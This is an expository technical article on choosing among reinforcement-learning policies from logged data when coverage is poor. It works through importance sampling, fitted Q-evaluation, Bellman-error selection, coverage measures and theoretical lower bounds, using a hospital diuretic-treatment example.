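# Choosing among policies from logged data when coverage is poor: how model-free and model-based methods fail

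## The selection problem and what poor coverage means

Offline policy selection means choosing among several decision rules, called policies, using only records of decisions made by a different policy. The problem comes up in medicine, robotics and recommendation, wherever trying out each policy would be too expensive or hurt someone. A policy takes the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The policy that produced the records is the behaviour policy, and the candidates are the target policies. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses the behaviour policy's records to estimate how well a target policy would do.

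A log records outcomes only for the actions that were taken, and it contains little data on situations that the behaviour policy rarely reached. If a target policy would often take other actions or reach those situations, the log covers that policy poorly.

### A hospital as a decision process

Every morning, a hospital team decides whether a patient who is short of breath should get a loop diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid through the kidneys. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 36,570 hospitalizations in Michigan to look for a better rule. It sorts each patient-day into one of 60 states, using data such as vital signs, laboratory results and past medication. The two actions are giving the drug and not giving it. The reward is zero until the stay ends or reaches its eighth day,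 then +100 for a patient who leaves alive and −100 for one who dies. The behaviour policy is the clinicians' own pattern of prescribing.

This is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (0.99 here, so a reward counts one percent less for each day it is delayed). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Patients fit that assumption only roughly. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise this issue about a 2025 study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study described patients by 14 current variables, so two patients with different histories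 could have identical descriptions in the model.

A policy's quality is its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards it would collect on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

For the clinicians' policy on patients admitted in 2019, Lee and colleagues estimate a return of 87.56. That is the estimated percentage who survive (93.78) minus the percentage who die (6.22), with no apparent discounting, so one point of return corresponds to half a percentage point of mortality. Policy selection takes the reward as given, but people choose the reward and can choose it badly. The vasopressin study subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point for each reduction in the dose of another drug. Murray and colleagues note that enough of these small rewards could outweigh the penalty for dying.

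Most of the methods work through a finer-grained quantity than $J$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from starting in state $s$, taking action $a$, and letting policy $\pi$ act from then on. Average it over the starting states, with $\pi$ choosing the first action, and the result is $J(\pi)$. The Q-function obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

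where $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average over the actions that $\pi$ would take in $s'$. In words, the value today equals today's reward plus the discounted value expected tomorrow.

In an invented example, a patient gets the drug, earns no reward today, and tomorrow moves with probability 0.9 to a state worth 95 and with probability 0.1 to a state worth 20. The expected value tomorrow is 87.5, so the value today is 0.99 × 87.5, or about 86.6. If a candidate Q-function has the correct values for tomorrow but assigns 60 to today, it violates the equation by 26.6, and this difference is called its Bellman error.

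A log, though, records only whether each patient improved or got worse, not the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Applying the check to a single patient gives the temporal-difference (TD) error, which isn't zero even for the correct value of 86.6. That value is about 7.4 too low for a patient who improved and 66.8 too high for one who got worse. These errors average to zero over many patients, but their squares do not, which causes trouble for several of the selection methods.

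### Estimating a return from someone else's records

The oldest approach, importance sampling, reweights the logged returns. In one of the 60 Michigan states, clinicians gave the diuretic 34% of the time, and the policy that Lee and colleagues learned would always give it. A logged day with the drug therefore gets a weight of 1/0.34, or about 2.9, and a day without it gets zero. The weights for each day of a stay are multiplied together, so a patient who spent eight days in such a state and got the drug every day would count about 5,600 times, and anyone who missed a dose would count zero. The estimate is right on average, but it can depend on a few patients, and its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

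Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the long products. It starts from a guess at the target policy's Q-function, uses the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute an improved value for every logged transition, fits a regression to those values, and repeats. A third method is to run the target policy many times in a simulator and average the returns. Engineers can write the simulator from known physics or train it on the log.

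Basic importance sampling leaves almost nothing to adjust, as long as the log records how likely each action was. Hospital records don't include these probabilities, so Lee and colleagues had to estimate them for clinicians state by state. They also had to choose the number of states, which they varied from 20 to 160. The other methods all require choices. FQE needs a type of regression model, usually a neural network of some size, along with a learning rate and a stopping point. A simulator needs physical constants or a network design. Even the variants of importance sampling that cap extreme weights require choosing the cap.

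In ordinary machine learning, a developer would settle such choices by checking predictions against held-out answers. Here that would require the target policy's true return, which nobody has observed. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, called a search over settings infeasible for that reason. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used FQE to choose among trained policies with some success. They found it fairly robust to how long FQE itself was trained, but left the choice of its other settings as an open problem. Using OPE to tune a learning algorithm thus creates a second tuning problem, and according to *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022), there is no apparent reason to expect the second to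 be easier.

### Picking a policy and picking an evaluator

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two selection tasks that are easy to confuse. The primary task, which is the one the hospital cares about, is to pick the policy with the highest return from several candidates. The secondary task is to compare several Q-functions, or several simulators, produced with different settings, and pick the one that most accurately predicts the return of a single fixed policy.

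A selector is a rule for making that second kind of choice. Bellman-based selectors score each candidate Q-function by how badly it violates the Bellman equation on held-out transitions, and keep the one with the lowest score. Selectors for simulators can compare simulated next states with logged ones. The two tasks sometimes overlap. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) applies Bellman errors to Q-functions that each come with a different policy, so choosing a function also chooses a policy.

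Much of the controlled evidence concerns the secondary task, so it matters how a mistake there reaches the primary one. Suppose rule A has a true return of 88 and rule B a true return of 85. For A the selector finds an accurate Q-function, which predicts 88. For B it settles on one that predicts 91. The hospital adopts B and gives up three points of return, which on the Michigan scale is one and a half percentage points of mortality. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the two errors, estimate minus truth. Then

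$$\hat J(B) - \hat J(A) = \big[J(B) - J(A)\big] + (e_B - e_A),$$

and B wins wrongly whenever $e_B - e_A$ exceeds A's true lead. Had the selector flattered A by the same six points, the estimates would have been 94 and 91 and the choice correct. Large errors can be harmless if every candidate shares them, while small ones matter when the candidates are close.

When coverage is poor, an evaluator is unlikely to make the same error on every candidate policy. Errors tend to be largest for policies that depart from what clinicians already do, because few records are relevant to them. Choosing the highest estimate then favours the candidates whose values are overestimated most. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues describe this pattern in one of their control tasks, where FQE had often greatly overestimated a single candidate when selection by FQE gave a poor policy.

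### Measuring coverage

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that target policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the logged data with that state and action. The ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ is 1 where the log matches the policy's needs, and large where the policy goes often and the log seldom does. Theorists summarize it in two ways:

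$$C^\pi_\infty = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right].$$

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses the maximum, called the concentrability coefficient. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use the maximum in one guarantee and the average under the target policy in another.

The maximum and average ratios can differ a lot. Ignoring actions, suppose a state makes up 0.1% of the log. If the target policy spends 1% of its time there, the maximum ratio is 10, but the average is only about 1.08 because the policy is nearly always in well-covered states. If it spends 20% of its time there, the maximum rises to 200 and the average to about 41. A poorly covered state can make the maximum large even if the policy rarely visits it, because only the average weights each state's ratio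 by how much time the policy spends there.

If a state has a logged frequency of 0.001, a log of 1,000 independent transitions contains one visit to it on average, and the chance of no visit is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The chance of exactly one visit is about the same. So nearly three in four such logs hold at most one example of a state in which the second policy above would spend a fifth of its time. It takes about 3,000 transitions to reduce the chance of no visit to 5%. Coverage in real logs is worse than this calculation suggests because their transitions come in stays or episodes. One patient who remains in a rare state can supply all of its records, so the same number of records can come from fewer separate visits.

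If the logged frequency is zero, the ratio is infinite, and collecting more data under the same behaviour policy won't help. If the frequency is small but above zero, more data helps, though the amount needed may be impractical.

Poor coverage can also build up from mild disagreement. If clinicians treat 34% of the time, a policy that always treats has a ratio of only about 3 on a single day. But if a state arises only after eight straight days of treatment, clinicians would bring a patient there with probability $0.34^8$, or roughly 0.0002, and the ratio is again about 5,600. When many different histories lead to the same state, the state ratio stays far below the product of the daily ratios, and methods that work with states, such as FQE, can do much better than importance sampling.

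Much of the earlier theory measured coverage by the worst ratio over every possible policy, which requires the log to cover all of them. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts this with the weaker requirement of covering only the best policy, which is enough to learn a policy that competes with it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the two conditions all-policy and single-policy coverage. Policy selection by FQE falls between them. The log has to cover every candidate, including the bad ones, because FQE can overestimate the value of a bad policy that the log barely covers.

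Nobody can calculate the coverage ratio directly from a log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes this point about the best possible policy, which is unknown. A candidate policy is known, but how often it would reach each state depends on how the environment responds in situations the log may not include. Practitioners therefore use proxies such as the effective sample size, which estimates how many logged cases still carry weight after importance sampling. For the Michigan policy, it was about 3,168 out of 6,805 hospitalizations. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through the two states where the policy departed from what most clinicians did, it was only about 550. Only a team that still controls data collection can choose a logging policy with evaluation in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas and Persson, 2026) works out which logging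 policies give the smallest evaluation error.

### Yardsticks, and what "worse than random" means

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) found no measure that the whole field accepts, and report three in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated and true return. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true returns, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Regret is the return of the best candidate minus the return of the one selected. Regret@k lets the evaluator shortlist k policies and subtracts the return of the best of them instead. Some papers divide regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

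The measures can disagree sharply. The table gives invented estimates for four policies.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 88 | 86 | 84 | 80 | | | |
| Evaluator 1 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Evaluator 2 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 95 | 3.75 | −0.2 | 8 |

Evaluator 1's estimates are far off for every policy but still lead to selecting the best one. Evaluator 3 estimates three of the four policies exactly, but its error on the fourth leads to selecting the worst policy.

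"Worse than random" means something different for each measure. In the secondary task, it means that the evaluator a selector picks has a larger average error than one drawn uniformly from the same candidates. If three simulators predict 88, 84 and 60 for a policy whose true return is 88, a uniform draw has an expected error of about 10.7, and a selector that always chooses the third has an error of 28. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use the phrase in this sense. A selector can be worse than random in this sense without leading anyone to deploy a bad policy, because a simulator that underestimates every policy's return by the same 28 points still ranks the policies correctly.

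For rankings, doing worse than chance means having a negative rank correlation, since randomly shuffling the candidates gives zero on average. With only a few policies, a single negative correlation is weak evidence that a method does worse than chance, because a random shuffle will often produce one.

For the choice itself, it means a higher average regret than picking a policy uniformly at random from the list. In the table, random choice has an average regret of 3.5, the mean of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues compare their methods with this baseline, and of the three senses this one is the most relevant to a team that has to choose a policy. It can disagree with rank correlation even among four policies. An evaluator that orders them B, D, C, A has a rank correlation of −0.4 but a regret of 2, which is better than the random baseline. One that orders them C, A, B, D has a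 rank correlation of +0.4 but a regret of 4, which is worse than the baseline.

All of these baselines depend on the set of candidate policies. When most of the candidates are good, a random pick does well, and a sensible method can fall below it while losing very little. Beating random is easy when there is one good policy among many poor ones, so it is then little evidence that a method selects well.

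Authors also describe some failures as "catastrophic", but this literature has no agreed threshold for the word. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use it for selectors that work in one environment and do very badly in another, without giving a cutoff. Lee and colleagues use it for having no reliable estimate to choose by. Their final policy deferred to clinicians in states where the drug made little difference, and when they removed the deferral, no candidate reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set.

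## What theory proves about selection under poor coverage

If the log has no data from the states that determine which of two candidate policies is better, no selection method can reliably choose between them.

### Two environments with the same log

Suppose a hospital has two candidate rules. Rule A stays close to what clinicians already do, and its return is 80. Rule B does the same as Rule A for four patients in five. For the fifth, it takes an action that no clinician in the log took in that situation, and the patient enters a state that the log doesn't contain.

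Suppose two environments have identical rewards and transition probabilities everywhere the log covers. In the favourable one, the unlogged state is worth 100, so rule B returns 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 84. In the unfavourable one, it is worth 60, and rule B returns 76. B is the best choice in the favourable environment and A in the unfavourable one, and the wrong choice returns four points less in either.

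The probability of seeing any particular log is a product of starting probabilities, the clinicians' action probabilities, and the transition and reward probabilities for the states and actions that occur. All of these factors are the same in both environments, so every possible log is equally likely in both. A selector sees only the log. It therefore chooses B with the same overall probability $p$ in both environments, and its average regret is

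$$4(1-p) \text{ in the favourable environment}, \qquad 4p \text{ in the unfavourable one}.$$

The regrets in the two environments always add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more. Picking uniformly at random gives an average regret of 2 in each. Any selector that beats random in one environment is therefore worse than random in the other by the same margin. With $p = 0.9$, the regrets are 0.4 and 3.6.

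This holds for both model-free and model-based selectors. Rule B has different true Q-functions in the favourable and unfavourable environments, and both satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at every logged state and action. Accurate simulators of the two environments make the same prediction for every logged transition, so they fit the log equally well. Assuming realizability doesn't help, because the candidates already include the true Q-function or simulator. More records from the same clinicians don't help either. The team needs information from outside the log, such as pharmacology that rules out one of the environments, or a trial of rule B.

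### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

In practice the log may contain a little data on the critical state. Even then, selection needs no less data than evaluation in the worst case, although it only has to identify the better policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove this by turning each problem into the other.

A method that evaluates policies can also select among them. If it estimates every candidate's return to within $\varepsilon/2$, choosing the policy with the highest estimate gives a regret of at most $\varepsilon$. This is because the chosen policy's return is at most $\varepsilon/2$ below its estimate, and the best policy's is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above its own. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

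For the other direction, suppose someone has a reliable selector and wants to estimate a single policy's return, which lies between 0 and 100. They add a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode with a fixed reward $r$, and the other starts the original problem. The selector chooses between taking $r$ and following the policy. If $r$ is 50 and the selector chooses the policy, the policy's return is at least about 50, so the next comparison uses $r = 75$. Each comparison halves the interval, so seven narrow it to less than one point, plus the selector's own tolerance. The new starting state is fully known, so its records can be generated without collecting more data. Evaluation therefore needs little more data than selection.

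The equivalence holds only in the worst case. For example, when all the candidate policies have the same return, any choice is correct, although estimating that return may still be hard.

Evaluation can be very expensive. In the environment that Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues use to show this, an episode has $H$ decisions with $A$ possible actions each. At every step, only the action that the behaviour policy takes least often leads onward, and all the others lead to a dead end with no reward. The target policy always takes the rare action. The only reward is at the end of the chain, where it is 1 with probability either $1/2$ or $1/2 - 2\varepsilon$. The least common of $A$ actions has a probability of at most $1/A$, so a logged episode gets to the reward with probability at most $1/A^H$. The resulting bound for selection is about

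$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two actions, eight decisions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 12,800 episodes. With ten actions it is a billion.

The bound applies even to a log of uniformly random actions, because the environment can be designed after the behaviour policy is known. With such a log, plain importance sampling comes within roughly a factor of $A$ of the bound. Another estimator can do much better only if it relies on a further assumption about the environment, the log or the candidates.

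### When Bellman errors are enough

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also work out when a team can select by Bellman error instead. Each candidate Q-function comes with the policy that takes its highest-valued action in every state. The error here is the violation of the Bellman equation for the best possible policy, which uses the highest value among the next actions instead of a target policy's average. If a selector picks the function with nearly the lowest mean squared error on the log, its regret is at most

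$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

$C$ is the largest coverage ratio over the candidate policies and an optimal policy. FQE doesn't need the log to cover that optimal policy. $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the squared error of the best candidate function, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in estimating these quantities from the log.

More data shrinks only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. Suppose one candidate is 100 times the optimal Q-function and another is the optimal Q-function plus some noise. The first gives optimal decisions, because multiplying every value by 100 doesn't change which action is best, but its Bellman error is huge, so the selector picks the noisy function however long the log is. The guarantee is also loose. With eight steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a coverage ratio of 10 and a best candidate that is typically off by 0.1, it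 allows a regret of about 5 when the highest possible return is 8.

When the log covers all these policies and one candidate is nearly exact, Bellman-error selection can need less data than FQE. In a deterministic environment, the TD error equals the Bellman error, so the team doesn't need to fit another model. In a stochastic environment, the team has to fit a regression model to predict the Bellman error. This error is close to zero everywhere for a good candidate, so a small model may be enough, and the team can choose its size by held-out validation.

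The evidence for this saving comes from the control tasks of Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, where Bellman-error selection often had lower regret than FQE on small logs. The bounds alone don't establish it. Even with $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} = 0$, halving the guaranteed regret of Bellman-error selection takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the FQE bound they cite.

### Good coverage of features, poor coverage of states

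Large problems have too many states for a log to visit them all, so practical methods generalize from the states it does visit. A common approach describes each state-action pair by $d$ features, written $\phi(s,a)$, and models the Q-function as a weighted sum of them. The log then doesn't need to contain every state, only enough variety to learn the weights. This approach works well in ordinary regression.

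Over several steps, estimating a policy's value from logged data can fail badly even with the best possible coverage of the features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this for problems where every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in $d$ features. The logged features are spread evenly over all directions, so at every step the smallest eigenvalue of the logged average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is $1/d$, the highest value possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. Estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can still take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $H$ is the number of steps.

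When $d = 8$, each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only actions taken in the ordinary ones. The special state's feature vector is the sum of four ordinary feature vectors divided by 2. Because values are linear in the features, its value is twice that of an ordinary state. An ordinary state gives no reward before the last step, and one of its actions leads to the next special state, so the value doubles with every step back from the end. After ten steps, it is 1,024 times the mean reward in the last ordinary states.

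That last reward is +1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or 1/1,024. The policy starting in the special state is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. All the other logged rewards are zero, so the team has to distinguish the two cases from this reward alone, which takes on the order of $4^{10}$ samples, or about a million.

The coverage ratio from the previous section would have revealed the problem, but the feature measure does not. The ratio is infinite because every policy starts in a special state and stays in special states, where the log contains no actions. Wang and colleagues show that a modest amount of data is enough if the logged data is close to what the target policy would encounter, or if the features satisfy a stronger condition, which is a form of the Bellman completeness defined below.

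With discounting, even an infinite log may not be enough. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, need only two states and one feature to show it. In an example of this kind, state 1 pays nothing and leads to state 2, which repeats forever and pays $r$ each time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the states are worth $99r$ and $100r$. Give them the features 0.99 and 1, and the weight $100r$ reproduces both values exactly. If the log contains only departures from state 1, the Bellman equation for a candidate weight $w$ is

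$$0.99\,w = 0 + 0.99 \times w,$$

which holds for every $w$. All candidates have zero Bellman error, and no amount of data from state 1 reveals $r$.

### Every reachable state covered, and still too little data

In these examples the log has no actions from states that matter. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the log covers all policies by the strict maximum ratio, meaning that for every policy and time step, the probability of any state and action is at most 16 times its share of the log. They also assume that the Q-function of every policy belongs to a known class of two functions. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

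The construction poses a choice between two policies. The first takes a known payoff, worth 3/8 in suitable units. There are many intermediate states, and the second policy moves to one picked at random from a hidden subset, called the planted states. A planted state leads to a reward of 1 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to no reward. In one family of environments $\alpha$ is 1/4, so the first policy is better, and in the other it is 1/2, so the second is better.

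The log samples evenly from all the intermediate states, both planted and unplanted. No policy can reach the unplanted states, which lead either to another state, Z, or to nothing.

| | Gamble is worse | Gamble is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to the reward | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
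| Logged moves to the reward | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged moves to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged moves to nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The totals are identical. Z's reward differs between the two families, but the log has no records of it, and the coverage condition doesn't require any because no policy reaches Z. To tell the families apart, the team has to work out which states are planted, which requires seeing the same intermediate state more than once, and that is rare when there are many states.

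Foster and colleagues call the mechanism over-coverage because the difficulty comes from irrelevant states mixed in with the relevant ones. The difficulty doesn't depend on unreachable states. In a second theorem, actual policies generate the log, and the amount of data needed still grows with the number of states unless it is exponential in the coverage ratio or the effective length of an episode.

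The proof covers logs with up to a twentieth as many transitions as the cube root of the number of states. This limit grows slowly with the number of states, but that number can be enormous. If a patient's description has 20 variables with ten levels each, there are $10^{20}$ possible states, and the limit is about 230,000 transitions.

This result assumes that the log consists of separate transitions, drawn independently, which limits how far it applies to hospitals. Hospital records follow a patient through a whole stay, so they would link the first decision to its eventual outcome. Foster and colleagues leave open whether logs of whole episodes avoid the difficulty.

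### Bellman completeness and the partial-coverage guarantee

Theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming more about the candidate functions. A class is Bellman complete for a policy $\pi$ if substituting any function in the class for $Q^\pi$ on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the class. FQE makes this update in every round. If the result lies outside the class, FQE's regression can't represent it exactly, and the error carries over into the next round.

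Completeness is a much stronger assumption than realizability. Suppose there is a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its true value is 10, and a class containing only the number 10 is complete, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Adding 0 to the class breaks completeness, because the update turns 0 into 1, 1 into 1.9, 1.9 into 2.71, and so on without end. Enlarging a class can therefore destroy completeness even though it preserves realizability, so a team that switches to a bigger neural network to be safe may lose the guarantee. In the planted-state example, a complete class would need a separate function for every possible arrangement of planted states.

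Simulators offer a way around this condition. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of simulators that includes the true dynamics. Their algorithm finds the simulator that gives the logged transitions the highest probability, and keeps every other simulator whose predictions are close to it on the log. It scores each policy by its lowest return in any of these simulators, and outputs the policy with the highest score. With high probability, the output $\hat\pi$ satisfies

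$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once. Here $n$ is the number of logged transitions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. $C_{\pi^*}$ is never larger than the maximum coverage ratio of the comparison policy. It compares how wrong a simulator can be where that policy goes with how wrong it is on the log.

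The bound doesn't depend on the coverage of any other policy. As long as the true dynamics are among the simulators kept, a policy's score can't exceed its true return, so overestimation can't lead the algorithm to pick a poorly covered policy. In the two-environment example, both simulators fit the log, so the algorithm keeps both. Rule A scores 80 and rule B scores 76, so it picks A. In the favourable environment, A's return is four points lower than B's. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the algorithm will match policies the log covers, and the log doesn't cover B.

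Uehara and Sun compare this with a model-free algorithm that Xie and co-authors published in 2021, which also needs the log to cover only the comparison policy but requires its class of Q-functions to be Bellman complete. They caution that the two results are hard to compare directly because they rest on different kinds of function class, even though the comparison seems to favour simulators. Assuming that a model class contains the true dynamics is usually stronger than assuming that a Q-function class contains the true Q-function, because a simulator has to get the whole distribution of next states right, while a Q-function needs only one number for each state and action.

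In the planted-state example, two Q-functions are enough, but a class of simulators must contain one simulator for every arrangement of planted states. The logarithm of the number of simulators grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the amount of data that the theorem requires. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to any algorithm, including those that use simulators.

Uehara and Sun also point out that a class of simulators can be converted into a Bellman complete class of Q-functions. The model-free algorithm then works too, but it needs more data, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. This matters when the algorithm searches over all policies, including those that depend on a patient's whole history. Uehara and Sun count the ability to search all of these as an advantage of their method. For a list of ten candidates, the logarithm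 is only 2.3.

The theorem is about learning a policy. It doesn't cover picking the most accurate simulator for a fixed policy, because the algorithm never selects a single simulator. In principle, pessimism could still serve as a selection rule if the algorithm's worst-case scoring were applied to a short list of candidate policies.

### Coverage depends on the method

Each of these results uses a different measure of coverage, and the same log can have good coverage by one measure and poor coverage by another. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how several of these measures are related. The paper studies LSTDQ, which fits a linear Q-function by choosing weights that make the TD errors on the log uncorrelated with every feature. LSTDQ is one of the few methods with a guarantee that assumes realizability but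 not Bellman completeness.

Their measure, feature-dynamics coverage, takes three steps to compute:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the next step's features, under the target policy, from the current ones.
2. Start from the target policy's average features at the first decision, apply the regression over and over, and take the discounted average of the results. Call it $\mu_\phi$.
3. Compare it with the logged features by calculating $C_\phi = \mu_\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_\phi$, where $\Sigma$ is the logged average of $\phi\phi^\top$.

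For large logs, the error in the estimated return is then at most about $\sqrt{C_\phi/n}$, times factors that depend on reward size and horizon length. Under further assumptions, $C_\phi$ reduces to more familiar quantities.

| Setting | What feature-dynamics coverage becomes |
|---|---|
| A separate feature for every state and action | The average coverage ratio under the target policy, $C^\pi$ in the previous section |
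| States sorted into groups | A similar average ratio for the groups, using transition probabilities averaged over the logged members of each group |
| Linear features that are Bellman complete | The standard linear measure, which uses the target policy's true average features in place of $\mu_\phi$ |

The Michigan study sorted patients into 60 groups. Suppose the log lacks one type of patient who would be common under the target policy, but includes others from the same group. The ratio for that type is infinite, but the ratio for the group can be small, so the log may be good enough for a method that works with groups. The guarantee then depends on the missing patients having the same Q-values as the rest of their group, which can't be checked from the log.

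The two-state example shows the opposite. The target policy's true average feature is 0.9999 and the logged average of the squared feature is 0.9801, so the standard linear measure is about 1.02, or almost perfect coverage. But the regression in step 1 multiplies the feature by 1/0.99 each time, which exactly cancels the discount. The sum in step 2 therefore doesn't converge, and feature-dynamics coverage is infinite. This is correct, since the log contains no information about $r$. The standard measure is not designed for this case, because the feature isn't Bellman complete.

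Amortila and colleagues analyse how well one method estimates the return of one policy with given linear features. They don't offer a single number that a team could use to show that a log is adequate for neural networks, simulators and importance sampling.

### From worst cases to typical ones

A lower bound shows that, with too little data, every algorithm fails in at least one environment, though not necessarily the same one. It doesn't show how common such environments are. In the chain that Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues use, the only reward is at the end of the path that the behaviour policy is least likely to take. Real clinical logs may differ from this chain, because clinicians have usually had reasons for what they avoid, and a log may contain many routes to the same outcomes.

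The guarantees are just as hard to apply to a particular case. A team can seldom calculate one of these bounds to learn whether to trust its choice, because the bounds contain unspecified constants and coverage terms that depend on the unknown environment. They also assume that the chosen class contains the truth.

In the two-environment example, tossing a coin, oddly, gives the smallest worst-case regret. If the two environments are equally likely, every selector has the same average regret of 2, including random selection. The worst-case argument therefore can't explain why a method would do worse than random across many problems. For that to happen, the method's errors must be correlated with the environments where it is used, for instance because it overestimates policies that the log barely covers and those policies are bad. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

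Some evidence suggests that the difficulty also arises outside constructed cases. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues trained 90 policies for each of two Atari games and scored them with FQE on standard logs that weren't designed to be hard. The rank correlation between estimated and true returns was 0.12 in Seaquest and 0.02 in Breakout, close to the zero expected from a random ranking.

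## Model-free methods: how they score candidates and where the score misleads

Small hand-worked examples show where the main model-free methods make systematic mistakes. Importance sampling scores candidate policies directly, while the other methods below score candidate Q-functions for a single target policy.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a log contains 50 records of a one-step decision. The behaviour policy took a common action 99% of the time, which pays 0.5, and a rare action 1% of the time, which pays 1. Policy A always takes the common action and policy B always takes the rare one, so their true returns are 0.5 and 1. The importance-sampling estimate of a policy's return is

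$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $G_i$ is the total reward in record $i$.

Each record of the rare action has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 in B's estimate, so it adds 100/50 = 2. With $k$ such records, B's estimate is $2k$, while A's stays close to 0.5. Since $k$ averages 0.5, B's estimate averages 1, its true value, but any single estimate is 0, 2, 4 or a larger even number. The probability that the rare action doesn't appear is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605, and B's estimate is then 0, so A is chosen. The estimator is unbiased but picks the worse policy about 60% of the time. Its average regret is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

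Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection rule fair if it is never more likely to pick a worse policy than the best one, whatever the amount of data. With two candidates, a fair rule picks the better policy at least half the time. They show that selection by importance sampling is unfair, using an example much like this one, in which the alternative to the rare action is the behaviour policy itself. If the rare action has a small probability $p$, the rule stays unfair until the log has about $\ln(2)/p$ records, which is 69 here. Making the rare action rarer in their example widens the gap between the two policies and makes the correct choice less likely. In long episodes, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can be tiny. With two actions, 50 decisions and a single rewarded sequence, a team would need more than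 $10^{14}$ episodes before the rule became fair.

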